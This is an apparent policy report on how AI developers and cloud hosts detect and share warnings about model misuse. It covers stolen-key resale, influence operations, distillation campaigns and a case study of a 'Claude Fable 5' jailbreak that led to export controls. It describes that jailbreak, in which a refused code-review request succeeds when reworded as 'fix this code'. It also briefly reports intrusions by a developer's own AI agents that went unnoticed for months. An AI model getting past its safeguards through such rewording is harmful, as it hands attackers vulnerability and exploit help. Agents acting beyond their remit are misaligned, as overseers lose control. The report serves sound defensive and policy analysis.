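The victims in Google's November 2026 report on stolen-credential use were financial, retail, technology and transportation companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Sugue adds that the cases involved several cloud and model providers. Incident responders usually arrive after a client has called for help, so a security firm probably learned of these cases from the victims.

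Markovic (2026) reported in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* that the largest burst Google described, more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, cost the victim nearly $1 million. That is roughly $2 a call, or about $2,000 a minute. Cutting off the thief one hour sooner would have saved more than $100,000.

The thief was supplying Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited access to AI models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google's researchers concluded from this gap that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. A developer can't work that out from its own traffic, but anyone who watches criminal marketplaces can. They may not be able to say whose keys the service is using, so a developer warned on the basis of price alone might still have to find the stolen keys itself.

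Jet Night also announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. The victims are therefore the most likely to have noticed first. Google's figures measure how much the thefts cost, not when a host or developer learned of them, so they aren't evidence that anyone was warned earlier. They do show that the thefts were expensive enough for a prompt warning to matter a lot. Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to prefer stealing AI access over cryptojacking (secretly using a victim's computers to mine cryptocurrency).

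Some victims take much longer than a few hours to notice misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company had disrupted since December 2025, includes examples. Criminals with suspected ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests in with those of the keys' real owners.

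Whether a victim notices stolen access may depend mostly on how much the thief uses it. A thief who resells access runs up a huge bill that alerts the victim, but one who needs the model only for a few break-ins may add less to the bill than its normal monthly variation. Victims' reports are therefore a fairly good way to detect resale but a poor way to detect small-scale use, even though the latter may do more harm to other people.

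### Tips from a rival and from investigators

Anthropic's September report also gives the best public evidence on how often an outside tip starts a case. In its chapter on influence operations (covert attempts to manipulate public opinion), Anthropic explains how it found each of nine operations. It found two after outside tips and the other seven through its own detection systems and investigations.

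One tip concerned a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who was using Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a local radio station and tried to make it look like the work of local journalists. The tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary organization Wagner, and it led Anthropic to the network. The project also reported that Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017, and its reporting independently confirmed who was involved.

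The tip was useful, but by the time it came, the station was already broadcasting the material every day. Anthropic put the operation in the fourth of six categories on a scale of how far such campaigns spread. Warnings based on published material usually come late because someone has to see the propaganda before they can trace it. A developer can sometimes see a campaign while the operators are still writing the material.

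The other tip came from OpenAI, which told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its own platform. Anthropic investigated and found a user who was using Claude to write political posts for Kenya in batches of exactly 50, made to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary people. Many of the posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic removed the account and found no sign that the posts had reached a real audience.

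A rival developer is plausibly a good source of such tips, because a user who loses access to ChatGPT can open a Claude account the same afternoon and continue the same work. The developer that banned the user can tell the other what to look for in the new account. A cloud company that sells both models might also see the move, but only if the user buys both through its platform.

In both cases Anthropic says it began with the tip, so the tips probably gave it some earlier warning. Neither tip came from a host, and Anthropic doesn't credit a host with the first alert in any of the report's roughly forty operations, which include cyberattacks, surveillance, weapons work and fraud. But the influence chapter is the only one in which Anthropic promises to explain how it found every case, so the other chapters could omit a tip from a host.

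Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists "intelligence partners" among the ways the company identifies misuse, alongside its own detection tools, enforcement team and public sources. The page doesn't say how many cases come from each.

A rival's public statement can have a similar effect to a private tip. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three intrusions by its own AI agents. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter published by the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

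The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, but doesn't prove it. No customer was misusing Claude in these incidents, so they don't belong with the other cases in the table. But they show that a developer can hold evidence of a serious problem for months without looking at it. An outsider can help in such a case without any private data. It may be enough to say publicly what went wrong, so that other companies check for the same thing.

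### What developers found on their own

Developers credit their own detection in most of the misuse cases they have published. In mid-September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the company spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations.

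The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 are another example. About 24,000 fraudulent accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. MiniMax, one of the three companies involved, was responsible for over 13 million of them. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Developers know their own launch dates, so they can look for such jumps. Partners only corroborated who was behind the campaigns, so the case is not evidence that partners can give earlier warning.

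Later campaigns were larger, and some would have been very hard to spot from any one account's volume. In one ten-day period, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, which is less than many office workers send. Alibaba's campaign produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. A host that watched only for unusual volume might have noticed some of Alibaba's accounts but none of Moonshot's. Shared payment cards or addresses might be a better clue, since they can link fake accounts even when each one sends few requests.

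Partners have also helped respond to misuse that Anthropic detected itself. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application that involved making a virus more dangerous. The request led investigators to a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform normally used zero data retention to hide what the researchers asked. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

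Sometimes Anthropic is the outside company that notices misuse of another company's model. In April 2026 it found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and that these personas had talked to at least 25,000 real users. The studio used other companies' models for smaller jobs, such as suggesting replies and making profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies, and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps got past their app store reviews. The studio's servers ran on Google Cloud, so Anthropic was also telling Google about one of its own cloud customers.

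Anthropic saw part of an attack on a competitor when the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of another American company's best model. Zhipu used Claude mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic doesn't mention warning the competitor in its account of the campaign, though it says it shared intelligence with industry partners where appropriate.

### Why published cases are not a sample

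The shares found here, two cases in nine started by outsiders and none by hosts, can't be treated as general rates. Even if Anthropic had picked its nine influence operations at random, two out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 60%. The selection wasn't random, since Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

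Routine cases are much more common but less well documented. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It says its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. Some of those investigations may have started with a tip from outside the company, but the published figure doesn't separate them from the rest.

Which cases the public hears about depends partly on who writes them up. Developers mostly write about misuse they caught on their own systems. Mandiant writes about clients who knew something was wrong and called for help, so its reports leave out companies that never noticed a stolen key. Microsoft and Google also sell security services, and reports of clever discoveries help advertise them. This doesn't make the reports false, but each company writes most about the kind of detection it does itself.

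Warnings from hosts may be especially likely to stay private. Bloomberg learned of Microsoft's warning to OpenAI from anonymous sources, and without them the public might never have heard of it. A host may have promised its customers confidentiality, or may not want to disclose that criminals were using its platform.

Published cases could understate how often hosts alert developers to misuse. Suppose a developer handles 600 cases of misuse in a year, 500 that it found itself and 100 that hosts reported. If it publishes 5% of the cases it found and 1% of those hosts reported, readers will see 25 of its own cases and one from a host. Hosts will seem to have reported about 4% of cases, when they actually reported 17%. The bias could also run the other way, if companies like to publicize successful cooperation and say little about routine bans from their own systems.

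Some cases never reach a developer. For example, if AWS quarantines a stolen key and tells only the customer, the case won't appear in the developer's reports and probably won't appear in AWS's either. No report includes misuse that nobody notices. This is a particular problem for judging early warning, because warnings about such misuse would be the most valuable.

The published record also leaves out tips that turned out to be wrong. Companies have little reason to announce that a partner reported an innocent customer, or that their investigators spent a week on a lead that produced nothing. All Eyes on Wagner and OpenAI were right about the users they reported, but a reader can't tell how many tips Anthropic received that year. Without that number, nobody outside the company can say how much checking it takes to find a useful tip.

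## Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and switched it off worldwide that Friday, after Amazon reported a jailbreak to Anthropic and then to the US government. This is the most public warning from a host so far. The people involved still disagree about much of what happened, including whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

### From release to shutdown

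Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9. They share an underlying model, and Fable's stronger safeguards were meant to keep the public from using its hacking skills. According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, the company told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government did not object.

Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, and Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about another matter. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with Amazon, that he brought up the finding and the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-powered attacks could endanger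 the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' frontier models.

At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, Axios reported without naming them.

Shortly after 5 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, which required government approval before the company could offer either model to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals in the US. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the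 public was already using.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Fable had been available for less than four days before the shutdown, which lasted more than eighteen days. The shutdown also removed Fable from AWS, so Amazon's warning led to Amazon losing a product it was selling.

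### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest public description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a company that helps organizations handle reports of security flaws. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. When they then asked the models to "fix this code", Fable did, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

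A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses. For example, a criminal could paste in the code of a popular online-shop program, ask for a repaired version and compare the two. The changed lines would show where to attack shops still running the original.

Anthropic adds that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but the two accounts may describe the same output, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack and see whether it still works.

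### Had the government asked for the test?

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Herrera and Nolan's sources instead say that Jassy raised the matter himself on an unrelated call. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

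Both accounts could be true. Officials might have asked for feedback after Jassy brought up the jailbreak, or asked weeks earlier what Amazon thought of Anthropic's models in general. If the government requested the test, though, the episode is better evidence of what officials can learn by asking a company with skilled researchers than of whether hosts volunteer warnings.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the jailbreak?

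White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's side on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei had refused. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly", he wrote. He opened by saying that this was what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026), so he was at least partly relaying what others had told him.

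Other officials gave similar accounts. One told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort, and Politico reported that Bessent had told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. According to Security Affairs, Anthropic said publicly that Lutnick gave no specific reason in his letter either, and that the company had worked out the reason from conversations.

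Officials and Anthropic both say that Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and neither says that the company offered to take the models down before the order. They differ mainly on what happened before 1 p.m. Officials may have considered the morning's calls about the jailbreak sufficient warning, while Anthropic may not have heard the words "national security threat" until the afternoon. The call records would probably settle this, but neither side has published them.

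Officials' demand for a fix within 90 minutes was probably, in practice, a demand to withdraw the models, because Anthropic needed up to two and a half weeks to train and test the safeguard that eventually satisfied the government. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have been enough, and that Anthropic had been "overly confident" in dismissing the finding as isolated.

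That complaint would be stronger if Anthropic had already had Amazon's report for some time. Kahn wrote that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. If the researchers started testing after the release, Anthropic had at most about two days' notice before Jassy spoke to Bessent.

### How serious was it?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic named eight models that had tried the exploit, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos.

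These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples would not have helped an attacker much, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do on other code. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves. This is a sensible way to check whether a model will answer, but a poor way to find out whether Fable can spot flaws that other models miss. That would require giving Fable and competing models difficult code with unknown flaws and comparing what each found. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

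Sacks argued that a way to operate a "cyberweapon" must be serious. The term "cyberweapon" would be fair if the jailbreak had unlocked everything Mythos can do, such as finding several flaws and chaining them into a complete attack on its own. Nothing in the public descriptions of Amazon's paper shows Fable doing this.

Anthropic called the behavior routine defensive work. That description fits the repairs better than the exploit, because the list of restricted uses that Anthropic published in July puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable should refuse. The exploit is not very dangerous, since Haiku can also write it, but the safeguards may still have missed something they were supposed to stop.

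Moussouris went further than Anthropic and said this was not a bypass. In her view, defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and doing this work is the most valuable thing a model can do for them. She also predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behavior, and that trying would make the model worse for defense.

Her opinion carries weight because she had read the paper and has long experience with such reports. She set up Microsoft's first program to pay outsiders for finding flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, so others couldn't check her reading. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

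About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Moussouris also signed, but the other signatories apparently hadn't read the paper they were judging.

The officials' reported reply to Moussouris was about her politics and did not address her technical argument. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", and that it hadn't helped when Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief whom President Trump had fired, vouched for her analysis. Kahn reports that the source suggested Anthropic's decision to consult her may have helped bring on the controls. If that is right, Anthropic had Amazon's paper before the order came, even if the government had given the company no details.

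### The new classifier and what it cost

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department, which ordered the shutdown, had the experts best placed to judge whether it was necessary.

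The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable's classifiers already blocked many such requests on purpose, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin." Anthropic thinks Amazon's jailbreak got past only these precautionary blocks and did not reach the harmful uses they guard against. After the episode, Anthropic in effect widened this margin.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that this was exactly the harm she had predicted. She was right about the harm, but a 99% block rate for the reported technique is hard to reconcile with her claim that nobody could meaningfully fix it. She added that other US developers now had a reason to block too much as well, to avoid facing export controls themselves, and that most organizations that need help with defense will never qualify for Mythos.

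Fable's safeguards have done well in at least one independent comparison since then. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, measured how much it would cost an attacker to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attempts to break them, while breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI published this in late July, after the new classifier was added, so the result can't show how strong Fable's safeguards were on the day of the shutdown.

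### The suspicion of Chinese access

The news site Semafor reported that the government imposed the controls partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) attributes this to one unnamed person and says it was unclear which organization had gained access, how it had done so or how the White House knew. Nolan instead writes that Semafor reported a suspicion that the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Neither article gives evidence for the suspicion.

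Anthropic told Semafor that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If a group had gained access, misuse would already have been under way, and a host's login or payment records might have helped to trace it. But nobody has said that the suspicion came from Amazon or from any host's records.

### Why monitoring would probably have missed it

Amazon found the jailbreak by testing the model, and telemetry probably couldn't have revealed it. Programmers routinely ask models to fix code, so thousands of Fable's customers may have sent much the same request in its first two days. Their accounts, bills and network addresses would have looked normal. Even someone reading the prompts would have seen ordinary repairs, unless they knew that Fable was supposed to refuse some of this work. Amazon's researchers could recognize the problem because they had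 first made the same request openly and been refused.

Other outsiders have found weaknesses in the same way. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a jailbreak for Fable 5 developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body that sells no cloud services. The institute had the jailbreak working in single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic had reported this itself in the document it published with the model.

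The *warning gain* in Amazon's case is unknown. Calculating it requires knowing when Amazon told Anthropic and when Anthropic would have noticed by itself that the model would answer a refused request if it was reworded as a repair. Anthropic's testers might have found this the next day, or considered it acceptable behavior and never reported it.

### How the route changed the outcome

The same finding went to two places, and each could do very different things with it.

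Anthropic could reproduce the jailbreak, compare Fable with weaker models and adjust a classifier. If Amazon had told only Anthropic, Anthropic would probably have released a software update that few people noticed, or changed nothing if it decided the behavior was harmless. The government couldn't change the classifier, but it could press Anthropic to act or restrict who was allowed to use the model. It restricted access about a day after Jassy's call.

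The warning also reached officials who already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that the company had won approval to give Mythos to 111 organizations and then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecom firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Amazon's warning may therefore have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted. A different administration might have responded to the same phone call by asking CAISI to look at the paper.

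Officials may have taken the calls from the other companies as confirmation, but the number of warnings means little unless they rest on independent evidence. CNAS writes that officials received reports of researchers at several companies jailbreaking Fable, but Axios does not say what the callers knew. The calls would have been strong evidence of a problem if five teams had each broken the safeguards in their own way, but if five executives were worried because they had heard about Amazon's paper, they added political pressure and almost no information.

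There is a good argument for telling the government anyway, because a developer that has just launched a product has reasons to play down its flaws, and somebody else should be able to step in if it dismisses a serious warning. Amazon, as one of Anthropic's largest investors, also had reasons to be cautious. But the government needed to check the finding before acting on it, and it had no established procedure for doing so.

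CNAS proposes such a procedure, in which CAISI and the NSA would receive new jailbreak reports, reproduce the attack, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity and share the results across the government. Testing the prompt on other models would have been especially useful in June, because officials had no independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that Friday that other models could do the same thing. A day or two of independent testing might have settled whether Anthropic was right, but if it was wrong, a dangerous model would have stayed online that much longer.

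Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Such a team could read a report that arrives on a Thursday night without waiting until Friday morning, but faster reading wouldn't have resolved the disagreement over how serious Amazon's finding was.

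According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 through Anthropic's new program on HackerOne without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They may also report it to other developers whose models have the same weakness. But the program pays nothing and doesn't cover other dangers, such as biological weapons. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

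### A scale for jailbreaks

Security researchers rate ordinary software flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A company that learns of a flaw with a very high score knows to act that day. Jailbreaks had no such scale in June, so Amodei could call the finding narrow and Sacks could call it serious without either contradicting an agreed measure.

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It proposed four criteria:

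- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique in the first place.

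A fuller draft followed in early July. It adds up the four scores and places each jailbreak on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated more severe. Finding it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

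The total sets a minimum level, so reviewers can't lower it. They can raise it if the rules seem to understate the danger, for example when one jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in common software or when nobody can block it soon.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

Anthropic's draft includes no score for the Amazon jailbreak, but the public evidence is enough for a rough attempt.

| Criterion | Evidence | Likely score |
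|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | Zero |
| Breadth | It worked on several flaws, mostly for finding and fixing them | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponization | The prompt is three words, but the researchers then needed several manual steps | Medium |
| Discoverability | The paper was confidential, but programmers type this request every day | High |

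Because the jailbreak provided no capability gain, it would rate CJS-0, or informational, on Anthropic's scale, even though the finding led to Fable's worldwide shutdown.

Amazon's technique is hard to score for discoverability because it arguably fits both ends of the draft's scale. Under the draft, a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public. The second description seems more important here, since keeping a paper secret does little good if people can find its method by accident.

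The overall result depends almost entirely on capability gain. If someone used the same prompt on a widely installed program and Fable found a dangerous flaw that no other model could find, the other three scores would barely change, but the jailbreak could jump from CJS-0 to one of the upper levels. Officials who believed on June 12 that the prompt gave access to everything Mythos could do would have scored it very high, while Anthropic would have scored it zero. The scale wouldn't have ended their dispute, but it would have shown them that they needed to test for capability gain.

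Moussouris argued for leaving the behavior alone because nobody could meaningfully fix it, but under the draft, the lack of any fix in the near future is a reason to raise the level.

Anthropic also wrote the rule that produces the zero, a few weeks after arguing that this jailbreak was harmless. The rule is reasonable, because blocking something that every attacker can already do elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders. Still, a developer shouldn't decide alone which weaker models count as a fair comparison.

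### Rival and later versions

CNAS suggested four criteria on June 26, before Anthropic published its own. Three resemble Anthropic's: how widely the jailbreak works, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, "depth", is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately, although a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task could let a model carry out much more of an attack than one that produces a single answer.

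By November, the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its Glasswing partners. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier-model developers, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for new models. The system grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

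## What developers and hosts have agreed to tell each other

Amazon told Anthropic promptly about the Fable 5 jailbreak, although nothing in AWS's published terms for Bedrock required it to. Companies can warn each other without a written agreement, but having one helps when a warning is hard to give, for example when the host has promised its customers privacy or the analyst who noticed the problem doesn't know whom to call at the developer.

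Five questions show how much an arrangement commits the companies to:

1. What does one company pass to the other?
2. In which direction does the information go?
3. How fast does it have to arrive?
4. What event triggers it?
5. Is sharing a duty, or only a permission?

Suppose a press release said that AWS was "sharing usage information to keep AI safe" with Anthropic. That could mean AWS sent Anthropic a monthly spreadsheet with the number of Claude calls from each country, or that AWS had to tell Anthropic within 24 hours whenever it suspended an account for breaking Anthropic's usage policy, and why. Only the second arrangement would reliably warn Anthropic in time to be useful.

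The published platform terms are contracts between a host and its customers. A clause that AWS "may share" something with Anthropic makes it hard for a customer to complain when AWS does so, but it gives Anthropic no right to demand it. A promise that Anthropic could enforce would normally be in the contract between the two companies, which is private.

### Amazon's terms for Bedrock

AWS's page on abuse detection no longer mentions sharing anonymized classifier metrics with model developers, but AWS probably still has permission to share them under broader language in its service terms. The AWS Service Terms of May 2026 let the company share information about a customer's use of another company's model with that model's developer, as long as the information doesn't include the customer's content. A count of requests that looked like malware seems to qualify. The clause doesn't mention anonymity,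 so AWS could apparently name the account.

This permission covers much less than AWS can see, and it leaves out most of a host's best evidence of theft. Read literally, the clause lets AWS tell Anthropic that the accounting firm's account made 200,000 calls to Claude overnight after the thief found the firm's key on GitHub. It doesn't clearly cover the leaked key or the login from an unfamiliar country, because neither is information about the use of Claude. It also doesn't let AWS tell Anthropic that the thief tried an OpenAI model first, because AWS may share information about each model only with its developer.

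AWS doesn't share retained prompts with model developers. That makes it hard to pass on a jailbreak found in a customer's traffic, because the jailbreak is itself a prompt. AWS's engineers could perhaps reproduce the technique from their own account and send Anthropic the prompts they wrote, much as Amazon's researchers sent their own test results in June. AWS hasn't said whether it would do this.

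On June 10, AWS added a clause requiring some Bedrock customers to share their content and the associated metadata with Anthropic. It deleted the clause on September 1, according to copies archived by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's own terms still allow it to review content from models it designates as "Covered Models", including content that customers send through a cloud platform. So Anthropic may have a Bedrock customer's permission to read prompts that AWS no longer sends it.

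A clause that AWS added on June 16, also archived by ConductAtlas, is of limited use for detecting misuse. Some Anthropic products, such as the programming assistant Claude Code, put metadata into the requests they send to Claude on Bedrock. The clause allows AWS to tell Anthropic which of this metadata a request contains, for the purpose of "product-level usage attribution", or measuring how much traffic comes from each Anthropic product. If Claude Code's traffic on Bedrock tripled in a week, Anthropic might learn that from these reports, but it would still have to find out whether a thief or a popular new feature caused the increase.

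Anthropic can also question Bedrock customers directly. The Claude terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* require these customers, like Anthropic's direct customers, to help Anthropic verify who they are and how they use the model. But this duty starts only when Anthropic asks, and Anthropic can't ask a customer about unusual activity if it doesn't know that the customer uses Claude. AWS has permission to share usage information and could fill that gap if it chose to.

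AWS's terms allow more sharing for Claude Platform on AWS, the marketplace version that Anthropic runs. AWS may share information about a customer's use with Anthropic, and Anthropic may share account and usage information with AWS. No other published AWS clause on Claude mentions sharing in both directions. If Anthropic caught a customer writing malware, it could tell AWS, and AWS could check what else that customer was running on its servers. However, neither company has to tell the other about misuse.

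AWS's terms name an outside recipient for reports of one kind of abuse. If its systems detect apparent child sexual abuse material, AWS may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit that collects such reports. The terms have no similar clause for someone who uses Claude to plan a cyberattack.

### Google's terms for Advanced AI

Google's arrangement with Anthropic gives the developer a much more direct view of customers' traffic. Google Cloud says that Anthropic requires customers using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic's tools search the logs directly, so nobody at Google has to decide whether a suspicious prompt deserves a warning, and no lawyer has to approve sending one.

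Customers must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* before they can turn on these models. The addendum, last changed on July 30, 2026, lets Google store prompts and outputs and review them for breaches of its policies and "any other contract terms such as use restrictions". It doesn't mention model developers. Developers' access to this data is based on Google's documentation and the developers' own terms. Anthropic's terms also cover "other data" about a customer's use of its Covered Models.

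None of these documents entitles Anthropic to the customer's name, payment details or login history. If Anthropic's classifier detects someone building malware with Fable, Anthropic may need Google's help to identify them. Google says its employees may contact the customer about flagged prompts and may suspend the account, but it doesn't say what they tell Anthropic or whether Anthropic has to tell Google what its own tools find.

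Anthropic's access to logs also depends on the model. Google applies its Advanced AI rules to Fable and Mythos, but it applies them to recent Opus and Sonnet models only when enrolled customers use those models within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic therefore can't search the logs of a thief who uses Opus outside the program. Google can extend the rules to other products, but it has promised customers who accepted the addendum 30 days' notice before adding one that is already generally available, which is a long time if Google is adding it because of an ongoing attack.

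These controls still apply when access is resold. A reseller of Advanced AI must include equivalent obligations in its customers' contracts and give Google the right to enforce them. So if a small consultancy resells Fable through Google Cloud, its clients can't avoid review just because they have no contract with Google.

Google's rules also cover several families of OpenAI models, including all versions of GPT Astra and GPT Sol. Google says in general terms that "Model Providers" analyze the logged data, but it explicitly says customers must share that data only in the case of Anthropic's models. OpenAI may therefore be able to examine its models' traffic on Google Cloud. AWS keeps the corresponding prompts on Bedrock to itself, and Azure customers get a different promise from either.

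### Microsoft's two sets of terms

Microsoft says that prompts and completions from the OpenAI models it runs on Azure "are NOT available to OpenAI". Microsoft's own systems look for abuse, and its employees may review flagged prompts and limit the customer's access. Microsoft's detailed description of this process doesn't mention warning OpenAI. Microsoft also doesn't share prompts and outputs with other developers whose models it hosts in this way.

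Microsoft's promise to Azure customers covers content and training data, so it doesn't rule out telling OpenAI that stolen keys are repeatedly being used from a certain network address. But in a separate description of its AI platforms, Microsoft says it doesn't share customers' "logs or content" with model developers. If "logs" includes records of logins and network addresses, this would rule out sharing much of the information that could be useful in a warning.

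Both statements are about the customer's own data. When members of Storm-2139 made images with a customer's stolen Azure key, the prompts came through the customer's account, but the customer hadn't written them. It's unclear from Microsoft's page whether its promise covers a thief's prompts. The reasons for protecting them are weaker, although a thief who breaks into a company's chatbot might also paste in that company's confidential documents.

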